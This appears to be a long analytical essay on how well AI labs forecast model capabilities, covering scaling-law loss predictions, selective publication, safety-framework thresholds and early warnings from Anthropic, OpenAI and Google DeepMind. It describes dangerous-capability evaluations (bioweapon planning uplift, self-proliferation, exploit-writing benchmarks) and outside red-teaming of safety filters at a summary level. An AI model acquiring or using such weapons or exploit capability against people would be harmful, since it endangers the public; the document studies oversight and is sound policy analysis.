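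OpenAI's staff seem to have expected something harder to measure. In the talk, one of them said that the test loss of GPT models is predictable and that lower loss "magically" brings greater intelligence in many intangible ways. Another speaker described the aim as a further tenfold jump in scale. These are loosely predictions, but nobody could score the claim about greater intelligence.

OpenAI released its loss figures almost two years later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets some of them beside Anthropic's capability index, a single score for each model computed from its results on many benchmarks:

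| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was released nine months after GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss was falling by about 0.022 a year in this period. At that rate, the drop equals about 15 months of progress. Without OpenAI's own forecast, we can't tell whether the drop matched it.

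GPT-4.5 fell short in usefulness compared with the alternatives. It gained 10 points on the index over GPT-4o through better pre-training, while o3 gained 22 with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. A lab could have predicted GPT-4.5's loss and benchmark scores perfectly and still misjudged how much people would want it. To predict demand, the lab would also have needed to forecast the reasoning models, including when they would arrive and what they would cost.

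Llama 4 Behemoth is harder to interpret. Meta announced it in April 2025, while it was still in training, and reported that it beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks. The following month, press reports said that its release had been delayed and that some staff doubted it improved enough on earlier models. The announcement included no forecast. The disappointment might have come from a loss above the predicted curve, weak post-training, or faster progress by rivals, and these explanations would have very different implications for Meta's ability to forecast.

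### What labs publish now

Despite OpenAI's plan to register predictions before future large runs, the launch page for its next much larger model, GPT-4.5, has none.

The most important recent disclosures are of results. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's pre-training loss for models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that labs rarely share this kind of data. He also noted that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, so Anthropic presumably makes such forecasts internally.

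OpenAI's chart shows each model's loss and date but not its training compute, so this history of losses is hard to turn into a record of forecasts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, praised OpenAI's transparency but wanted to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. With that chart, an outsider could fit a scaling law to the early models and check whether it predicted the losses of the later ones.

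Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, commented on the chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). His remark is too sweeping for benchmarks, since Meta's second step predicted accuracy on ARC Challenge from the probability of correct answers, which is a kind of loss. But it is fair for the abilities people care most about. For example, I know of no lab that published the loss at which it expected a model to become good at finding software vulnerabilities.

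Some smaller developers do publish projections. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the start-up Magic, fits curves to the company's training runs for loss on private code, research papers and mathematics problems, and extends them beyond the largest run. Magic has not yet reported results for the extended part of the curves, so anyone can check those projections when it trains a larger model. Marin's registered forecast for its largest Delphi model is still the clearest recent example of a forecast and result published together.

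None of the leading developers appears to regularly publish dated capability forecasts for its flagship models. OpenAI and Anthropic now share loss histories, and thezvi has called on Google and others to do the same.

### How selective publication changes the record

These are the published predictions for which a result is known:

| Forecast | Compute gap | Reported result | Made before the result? |
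|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss | At least 10,000 times | Very close | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| GPT-4, HumanEval | At least 1,000 times | Close on most groups of problems, too high on the easiest | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Llama 3, ARC Challenge | 3,800 times | Slightly too low | Date not given |
| DeepSeek, loss | About 1,000 times | Close | Date not given |
| Delphi, loss | 300 times | Within 0.2% | Yes, registered in advance |

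This looks like an excellent record, but its value depends on how often labs publish their failures. If a lab's forecasts succeed at a rate h, and it publishes a share p of its successes and a share q of its failures, then

published success rate = h × p / (h × p + (1 − h) × q)

Suppose labs publish half of their successes and one in twenty of their failures:

| True success rate | Published success rate |
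|---|---|
| 20% | 71% |
| 40% | 87% |
| 60% | 94% |
| 80% | 98% |

A lab that is wrong most of the time would then look almost as good as one that is usually right. Without selection, four published successes in a row would be strong evidence that a lab is usually right, because a lab with a true success rate of 80% is 16 times as likely to produce them as one with a rate of 40%. Under this publication rule it is only 1.6 times as likely, so the four successes are very weak evidence.

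The real values of p and q are unknown because outsiders don't see unpublished forecasts. Labs have a clear motive for secrecy, but it applies to successes too. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing loss figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, and said the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. An accurate scaling curve may be even more valuable to a rival, so a lab might hide its best forecasts as well as its worst. If it hid both equally often, the published success rate would still be right on average, though based on fewer cases.

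The pattern of publication suggests that labs were somewhat selective about which forecasts they released. The forecasts OpenAI and Meta published came with models they presented as successes, and the launches of GPT-4.5 and Behemoth included no forecasts. However, OpenAI voluntarily reported its miss on the easiest HumanEval problems and drew attention to Hindsight Neglect. Five results are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

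Labs also select for predictable targets when they choose what to forecast. Three of the five forecasts are of loss, the quantity most likely to follow a smooth curve, and OpenAI's HumanEval forecasts left out the problems its method could not handle. Both choices are sensible for checking a training run. But even if OpenAI had published every forecast it made for GPT-4, a high success rate on these targets would not show that it could predict a skill that smaller models lack.

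Labs can also change documents after publishing them. In *On GPT-4.5*, thezvi reports that OpenAI deleted a sentence from the GPT-4.5 system card that described the model as "not a frontier model". The sentence mattered because some of OpenAI's safety commitments apply only to frontier models. It was an assessment rather than a forecast, but a lab could revise a forecast on its own website just as easily, and the change would be hard to detect unless someone else had kept a copy.

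Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold old forecasts than new ones. If OpenAI did register predictions for GPT-4.5 before training it, a rival would learn little from them now, and publishing the whole list would let outsiders see for the first time how often such forecasts are wrong.

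## Forecasting duties and early warnings in lab safety frameworks

The predictions published for GPT-4 and Llama 3 helped their developers plan expensive training runs. Labs also want to know whether their next model could help someone build a weapon, and several have published safety frameworks that set out what they will do if a model approaches that ability. Labs have issued a few public warnings under these frameworks about models they had not yet released. In the three cases below where a lab then tightened its safeguards, it did so because it could not rule out the danger, but it had not shown that the danger was real, so it is hard to judge whether the warnings were correct.

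### Thresholds, intervals and margins

A capability threshold is a level of ability, named in advance, at which a lab must strengthen its safeguards or investigate further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, came into force on 14 May 2025 and had four:

| Threshold | A model reaches it if it can |
|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
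| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme |
| AI R&D-4 | Do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI models |

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. When version 2.2 took effect, every Anthropic model was under ASL-2. A model that reached CBRN-3 would need ASL-3, which adds protection against misuse and against model theft by criminals or other non-state groups.

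Nobody can measure a threshold like CBRN-3 directly, so Anthropic used tests meant to give warning before a model reached it. Staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had fully tested. If it was, they ran a full assessment, ideally finishing within about a month. The chief executive and a designated safety officer then decided whether the model was far enough below each threshold. If they could not show that it was, Anthropic would treat the threshold as crossed.

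A model counted as notably more capable if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, or if six months of post-training improvements had built up. Effective compute combines training compute with improvements in method. A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well on relevant tasks as the older model's recipe would with four times the training compute.

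On the invented loss curve used earlier, a model trained with 10²² FLOPs has a loss of 2.231, and the same recipe would need 4 × 10²² FLOPs to reach 2.149. If a lab improves its data and reaches 2.149 with only 2 × 10²² FLOPs, it has doubled its compute but quadrupled its effective compute. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on data relevant to its thresholds, such as code and science, but called the choice of method an open research question. It measured post-training improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric.

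Both triggers would have been met about equally often. Anthropic's policy cites estimates that the compute used for leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024, and that better algorithms added a further factor of 2.8 a year. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11.8 a year, so a fourfold increase takes a little under seven months.

A lab that tests regularly gets early warning only if it sets the alarm below the threshold. An earlier version of the policy specified a sixfold buffer. Suppose a lab sets the alarm at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the threshold, and tests after every fourfold increase. A model that just misses the alarm at one test will be at two-thirds of the threshold compute by the next. If effective compute grows 11.8-fold a year, the lab then has about two months before a model crosses the threshold,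 and a full assessment takes about one month.

This calculation assumes that the lab can forecast what a model will score at a sixth of the dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not "mature enough to make confident predictions" about how large the buffer should be.

A margin is hardest to set for an emergent capability. If an ability appears only once loss falls below 2.2, the 10²²-FLOP model in the example scores at chance, so its result provides no warning, and the ability is already present by the next scheduled test, at a loss of 2.149. A lab can reduce this risk by testing the steps of a dangerous task separately, for the same reason that scoring each step helps predict success on a long task.

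### The forecasting step

The full assessment in version 2.2 required staff to work out how someone could use the model to cause harm, test whether it had the necessary skills, and show that a realistic attacker could not get much better results than the testers had. Staff also had to make "informal forecasts" of whether further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next full assessment.

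A footnote specified two estimates, of how far widely available elicitation techniques might improve and of how the model would perform on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. Anthropic aimed to improve these forecasts until they could be "relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that they were not yet good enough for that in May 2025.

Yet the main decision already depended on a forecast, because staff had to judge whether the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Staff had to consider the months after testing, when a customer could fine-tune the model or a thief could steal it. Anthropic acknowledged that estimating the effects of such enhancements was very difficult. If a model was just below a threshold, the safety officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold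 increase, and choosing that limit would require predicting what the extra training would add.

The forecasting step could easily have produced predictions that someone could score. One of Anthropic's tests has 33 questions about biological weapons, and a model triggers the alarm if it matches or beats experts on more than 80% of them. Staff could have predicted that the next model would match or beat experts on 20 questions, with an 80% chance of a result between 16 and 25. After a few rounds, anyone with the list of predictions could have checked whether they were more accurate than extrapolating a simple trend. Anthropic's published biology results for its next flagship model include no predicted scores of this kind.

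### What replaced it

Anthropic's policy no longer includes the forecasting step. Anthropic (2026) released a rewritten policy, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the informal forecasts and the fourfold trigger appear only in the changelog's description of an older version.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days after judging that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Risk Reports must outline plans for monitoring risks, but they do not have to predict how capable the next model will be. They must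 also review earlier reports, covering changes in safeguards, decisions to use models internally and missed safety goals. The policy does not require this review to check past capability forecasts, though Anthropic could easily add such a check.

Anthropic also wrote that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It now asks for a strong overall argument instead of a passing score. This is probably sensible, because a fixed test can miss new risks or become too easy. But without a deciding score to forecast, forecasters can only predict Anthropic's conclusion, which depends on the company's judgement as well as on the model.

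The thresholds have also kept changing. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once. Anyone who predicted in February when a model would cross the research threshold would have had to choose by July which definition to use.

The research threshold now includes a forecast. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A model also crosses it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress to be twice as fast as it would be without significant AI contributions, automation is a plausible cause, and Anthropic finds that the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. To apply this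 test, staff have to estimate how fast progress would be without significant AI contributions, which they cannot observe.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, suggest that the rewritten policy may make it easier for Anthropic to be candid. Under the old policy, declaring that a threshold had been crossed could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. The same incentive could have biased forecasts downwards. Version 3.0 weakened that incentive by removing the implied commitment to pause. However, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

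### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4

The clearest warning came before the rewrite, in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. Anthropic released the model on 24 February 2025 (Wu, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*). The company said the model was far enough below CBRN-3 for ASL-2 safeguards, but that there was "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, 87 days later. It put Opus 4 under ASL-3 and kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. In its *System Card* (2025) for the two models, Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It described the stronger safeguards as precautionary and provisional.

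The test results for the three models give a mixed picture:

| Test | Alarm level | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in novices' weapons plans | Above 2.8 times | 1.53 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Weapons questions on which the model beat experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Successful attempts at a data-cleaning task | 20% | 13% | 28% | 33% |
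| Hard software problems solved | More than 21 of 42 | 9.7 | 15.4 | 16.6 |

The first two tests concern CBRN-3, and the other two are early checks on whether a model can do AI research by itself.

The first test did the most to change Anthropic's assessment. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and experts at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 was acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

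Opus 4 was therefore below the alarm level, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger. That was reasonable given how small the groups were. If the 13-point spread Anthropic reported for each group is a standard deviation, and each group had nine people, the ratio has a standard error of about 0.5, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. However, every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

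#### Was the warning right?

The answer depends on what counts as the outcome. The warning gave no number, and readers might take "substantial probability" to mean anything from 30% to 70%. These are the Brier scores under two definitions of the event:

| Event | Did it happen? | Score for 30% | Score for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applied ASL-3 to its next flagship | Yes | 0.49 | 0.09 |
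| Anthropic had shown by the launch that the model crossed CBRN-3 | No | 0.09 | 0.49 |

"Our next model" is also ambiguous, because Anthropic released two models on the same day and only one got the stronger safeguards.

The first definition has a bigger problem. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to apply stronger protections to its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. That decision made the prediction that the next model might require ASL-3 very likely to look correct, whatever the tests found.

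The tests do support the judgement that the next model would be closer to the threshold. Opus 4 did much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the planning trial, and several outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had performed about as well as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), in the planning trial, on the 33 weapons questions and on a virology test that included images. Anyone extending those trends would have expected little change in the next model. Anthropic's forecasters did better, perhaps because expert testers had noticed improvements that didn't show up in the scores, or perhaps because the forecasters knew what the next model would be. The public record doesn't show whether a good process or inside information explains their success.

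The 3.7 card also contained a smaller warning that is easier to check against later results. On the data-cleaning task, 4 of 30 attempts succeeded, which Anthropic described as below its 20% threshold "but close to it". Both later models passed the threshold.

#### Changing tests

Even numerical forecasts would have been difficult to score, because Anthropic changed how some of its tests were marked. It first reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved novices' plans by a factor of about 2.1, but the figure fell to 1.53 after Deloitte updated its marking scheme. A forecast of 2.5 for Opus 4 made under the original scheme would have looked accurate, but this would mean little because the result was marked under the new scheme.

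A set of long virology tasks has the same problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's card gives it a score of 69.7%. Anthropic would rule out ASL-3 below 50% and rule it in above 80%. The later card reports that Claude Sonnet 4 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with scores of 55% and 63.5% on two such tasks. Both scores are below 69.7%, so Anthropic must have changed the tasks or the scoring. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%.

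Tests also stop being useful as models improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already exceeded the human baseline on the virology questions with images, and Anthropic no longer used one set of laboratory questions to rule out danger because the scores were too high. Once a model has reached a test's warning level, that test cannot give early warning about its successor. Anthropic also noted that determining a model's status takes longer as it approaches a threshold. This makes the outcome least certain near the threshold, where forecasts matter most.

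### Warnings from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works similarly. It covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. BGR quotes OpenAI's definition of a High capability in biology, which is the ability to give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" who want to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI will not release a model with this capability until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

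OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach this level. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) dates the announcement to 18 June 2025. OpenAI's o3 model was still below the threshold at that time. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025) quotes Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, as expecting "some of the successors" of o3 to reach it.

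OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The product, which can browse the web and operate a computer, was the first the company treated as High in biology. OpenAI described the decision as precautionary, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The release came 29 days after the June notice and almost five months after OpenAI first warned publicly, in the February system card for its deep research tool, that its models were close to this threshold.

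OpenAI issued a similar notice about cybersecurity on 10 December 2025, saying it was planning as though each new model could reach High. GPT-5.2-Codex, released later that month, did not reach it. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution, and the first it had trained directly to find software vulnerabilities. OpenAI was therefore partly predicting the result of its own training choices, which an outsider could not have known.

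Google DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels and sets a lower alert threshold for each, so that an alert means a model might reach the level before the next round of testing. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It thought a revised model might reach the critical level within the next few months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. That November, it reported that the more capable Gemini 3 Pro was still below the critical level.

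| Warning | Date | What the lab predicted | First model treated as over the threshold | Lead time | Had the lab shown a crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology and other weapons | 24 February 2025 | Substantial probability that the next model would need ASL-3 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 87 days | No, but could not rule it out |
| OpenAI, biology | 18 June 2025 | Upcoming models would reach High | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | 29 days | No, a precaution |
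| OpenAI, cybersecurity | 10 December 2025 | Each new model could reach High | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 57 days | No, a precaution |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | 2025 | A revised model might reach the critical level within months | None by Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | None | No |

The lead times end at each model's release, so they provide little evidence of how much warning the labs had internally, or whether the labs issued the warning before training began. OpenAI had probably finished most of the work on ChatGPT agent when it gave notice in June, since it released the product a month later. The notice would have been useful to governments and biologists, but it came too late to change how OpenAI trained the model.

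### False alarms and missed warnings

The Google alert comes closest to a false alarm, but Google said only that a crossing was possible, so the alert was not wrong just because no crossing followed. Likewise, OpenAI said that each new model could reach High, and that statement was not wrong just because GPT-5.2-Codex did not. If a lab says "could" or "may" every time, its warnings can never be wrong, and readers can't learn from them whether the lab can tell a dangerous model from a safe one in advance.

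Each of the three models that a lab treated as over a threshold had a public warning beforehand, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If labs warned before only half of such models, there would still be about a 12% chance that all three had a warning. The three cases also come from only two companies, which decided both when to warn and when to treat a model as over a threshold.

A framework can also miss a danger by setting no threshold for it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. It listed them as a capability to investigate and left open whether they would need stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund report that version 3.0 removed all references to cyber operations, though Anthropic's Mythos models later stood out in cybersecurity. Anthropic still tested these skills, but it had no agreed level that staff could predict a model would reach.

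Before a lab can forecast when a model will cross a threshold for an emergent capability, someone has to think of that capability and decide how much of it would be dangerous. Expert forecasters helped Anthropic choose its priorities, so forecasting influenced both what the company looked for and how it interpreted the results.

### Putting dates on thresholds

Google DeepMind tried a more formal approach in its 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Its researchers tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether a model could obtain resources and copy itself) and reasoning about themselves. They also commissioned professional forecasters from the Swift Centre to predict when models would score highly on these tests. The median forecasts ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability.

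These forecasts are much better suited to scoring than the labs' warnings, because they concern named tests and the forecasters did not control the outcome. But the later forecast dates have not arrived, and neither Google DeepMind nor the Swift Centre appears to have published a full comparison of the forecasts with later results. That comparison would need new models' scores on the original tests, with similar tools and the same marking. The paper shows that a lab can commission dated forecasts of dangerous capabilities, but without the comparison it does not show how accurate they are.

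The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a similar requirement. Williams and Freund note that the chapter spells out the relevant provisions of the AI Act. Signatories must define tiers of risk and estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

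A probability distribution would be easy to score. Suppose a company gives a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within 3 months, 50% within 12 months and 90% within 30 months, and reaches it after 8 months. The Brier scores for the three dates are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.09. A forecaster who said 50% for every date would have scored 0.25, which gives the company a skill score of 0.64. One case proves little, but regulators could compare companies after several cases.

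Outsiders may never see the estimates, because companies send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and do not have to publish them in full. Companies also define many of the tiers themselves and could change a definition between the forecast and the outcome, as Anthropic has done with its own thresholds. The AI Office could deal with this by keeping each estimate with the definition in force when the estimate was made.

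The closest American rule is California's SB-53, which took effect in January 2026. Williams and Freund describe the quarterly reports it requires on companies' assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require companies to say when they expect to cross their next threshold.

### Vague warnings and preparation time

The labs' warnings are arguably too vague to count as forecasts. None of the four includes a probability, and only Google gave even a rough time limit. The labs also decide whether the predicted event has happened, and a lab that applies safeguards as a precaution can make its warning look correct without establishing what the model can do.

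A warning is meant to give people time to act, and Anthropic used that time. Anthropic said it prepared early because it wanted protections ready before it might need them and expected to improve them through use. Before launching Opus 4, it put the new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and paid outsiders to try to get past them. Testing of this kind revealed a small number of potentially effective attacks, and Anthropic found ways to fix them. It could not have done this on the older model if it had waited for the new model's results.

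A vague forecast can be enough for a decision like this. Suppose early preparation costs a lab $1 million, and being unprepared when a dangerous model is ready would cost it $10 million in delays. Preparation is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 10%, so the lab should prepare whether "substantial probability" means 30% or 70%. If preparation costs $5 million instead, the threshold is 50%, and the two readings lead to opposite decisions. Precision therefore becomes more valuable as safeguards get more expensive. Anthropic's policy estimated that meeting the ASL-3 security standard would take roughly 5–10% of its employees, and stricter standards would cost more.

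The warning did not prompt all of the preparation. By the time Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had already published research on its new filters, and it wrote in the card that it had made significant progress towards ASL-3. The company may have decided to prepare months earlier for reasons it never published. Anthropic also changed the standard while the work went on. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect eight days before the launch of Opus 4, excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers did not depend much on such people stealing the model, but the change makes it harder to tell whether 87 days was enough to meet the standard in force when it gave the warning.

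A lab can make these warnings possible to score without losing their practical benefit. Anthropic could have written that its next flagship had a 60% chance of improving novices' plans by a factor of more than 2 under the current marking scheme. Its security staff would have had the same reason to start work, and the forecasters would have learned something about their accuracy by May.

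## Internal tracking of capability trends at Anthropic and OpenAI

Besides testing models against the thresholds in their safety frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI track how fast their models are improving and how much AI speeds up their own research. Both published some of these figures in 2026. Almost all of the figures describe models that already existed, but OpenAI also set itself a target with a deadline, and outsiders can compare Anthropic's trend line with any forecast the company may have made.

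### How Anthropic's index works

Anthropic's capability index gives each model a single score. It is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from public results. Anthropic introduced its version in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. That index used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

The method is called item response theory. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale. A common version of the formula is

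score = σ(s × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is the S-shaped curve used in earlier sections and s sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. An algorithm finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. A model therefore doesn't need a result on every benchmark, though its score becomes less certain the fewer it has.

Here is an invented example with s = 0.1:

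| Model's ability | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 130 | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 160 | 95% | 50% |
| 170 | 98% | 73% |

If a model scores 50% on the harder benchmark, its ability is 160, even if nobody has tested it on the easier one. Testers with only the easier benchmark will struggle to tell 160 from 170, because the scores differ by 3 percentage points and a few faulty questions could hide that difference. Such a benchmark is called saturated.

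To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots its own models' scores over time, keeping only the models that beat every earlier one. It chooses a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

Suppose a lab's best models appear in months 0, 6, 12, 15 and 18 and score 120, 126, 132, 135 and 144. The first four gain a point a month, and then the fifth jumps. If the model at the breakpoint counts in both fits, the ratios are:

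| Breakpoint | Slope ratio | Slope ratio if the last model had scored 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Month 12 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Month 15 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

The same five scores can therefore suggest a modest speed-up or a tripling. With a late breakpoint, the ratio depends almost entirely on the newest model, whose score is usually the least certain.

### The jump at Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried breakpoints at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Mythos Preview appeared to be above the earlier trend, but its error bars were large. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the new model, so only a few could help determine its score.

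Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make the jump look bigger or smaller. It found that the ratio stayed relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks and models, but that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data and methods. A rise of some kind seems well supported, though the figure of 4.3 is only a rough estimate.

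Anthropic also ran a walk-forward check, a kind of backtest. It recalculated the index as of each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. Anthropic described the check but did not give the error for each model, which would have shown how well a plain trend line forecasts Anthropic's next release.

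Anthropic later published enough data to calculate the trend's error for Mythos Preview. It fitted a trend of about 13.6 index points a year to its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months of progress at the earlier rate. An internal forecast would have needed a smaller error than that to show skill.

### Whether AI caused it

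The slope ratio can show that progress sped up but not why, and the cause matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI assistance had not doubled its pace.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviewing the people behind the advances it could identify. It concluded that they had made these advances without significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic could not publish the details, but it gave some of them to outside reviewers.

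Anthropic also pointed out that the rise reflected work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it didn't measure what the new model would contribute. That is true, but it is irrelevant to whether AI caused the rise, because earlier models could have done so.

The third reason rests on a survey in which technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The typical answer was about fourfold, with a wide spread. Anthropic argued that research doesn't speed up by the same factor, because ideas also have to be tested with scarce computing power, and that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the reported gain, or about fortyfold. If the pace of progress scales as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast. That conclusion depends on the power Anthropic assumed, which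 nobody has measured well, and on staff's estimates of their own productivity, which people often judge poorly.

Finally, Anthropic followed up several early reports that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Each contribution was real, but smaller than first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledged that it had checked only positive claims, so the total left out any contributions that nobody had noticed.

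#### The survey of 18 people

In a separate survey of 18 people about the model's strengths and weaknesses, one thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Respondents said it was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, checking its own work, and judging which ideas are good.

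Anthropic treated the answers as evidence that the model could not replace junior staff. It suspected that the numbers would have fallen further if it had discussed the question with respondents to clarify it, as happened with the previous model, but it did not do so. The sample is too small to support much either way. If the 18 were a random sample, one yes would be consistent with anything from almost nobody to about a quarter of the staff saying yes.

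The four people who gave a 50% chance made real forecasts, with a deadline in about July 2026. But a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whatever happens, so their scores can't show how good their judgement was. Anthropic would have learned more by asking all 18 people for a probability.

### How large the jump was in cybersecurity

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview largely because the model was good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses outside data to check how large an advance this was. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and fitted a straight line to scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead.

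Some people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The first comparisons also relied on saturated benchmarks, and the gap became clear only when researchers released harder ones. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the gap in April might therefore have looked wrong until the harder benchmarks came out.

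Epoch AI's result mainly concerns writing exploits. Epoch AI found much less evidence of a jump in the ability to find vulnerabilities, because companies also began spending far more on looking for them. Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million in credits, so a sharp rise in reported vulnerabilities could reflect increased spending as well as improved skill.

Seven months is not much more than the five months on Anthropic's general index, especially given the uncertainty in both. Yet the ability to complete a whole attack changed far more abruptly than either index. In the card for its later model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave results on ExploitBench, in which a model attacks 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The benchmark divides an attack into 16 steps:

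| Model | Average steps completed, out of 16 | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.1 | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.8 | 132 |

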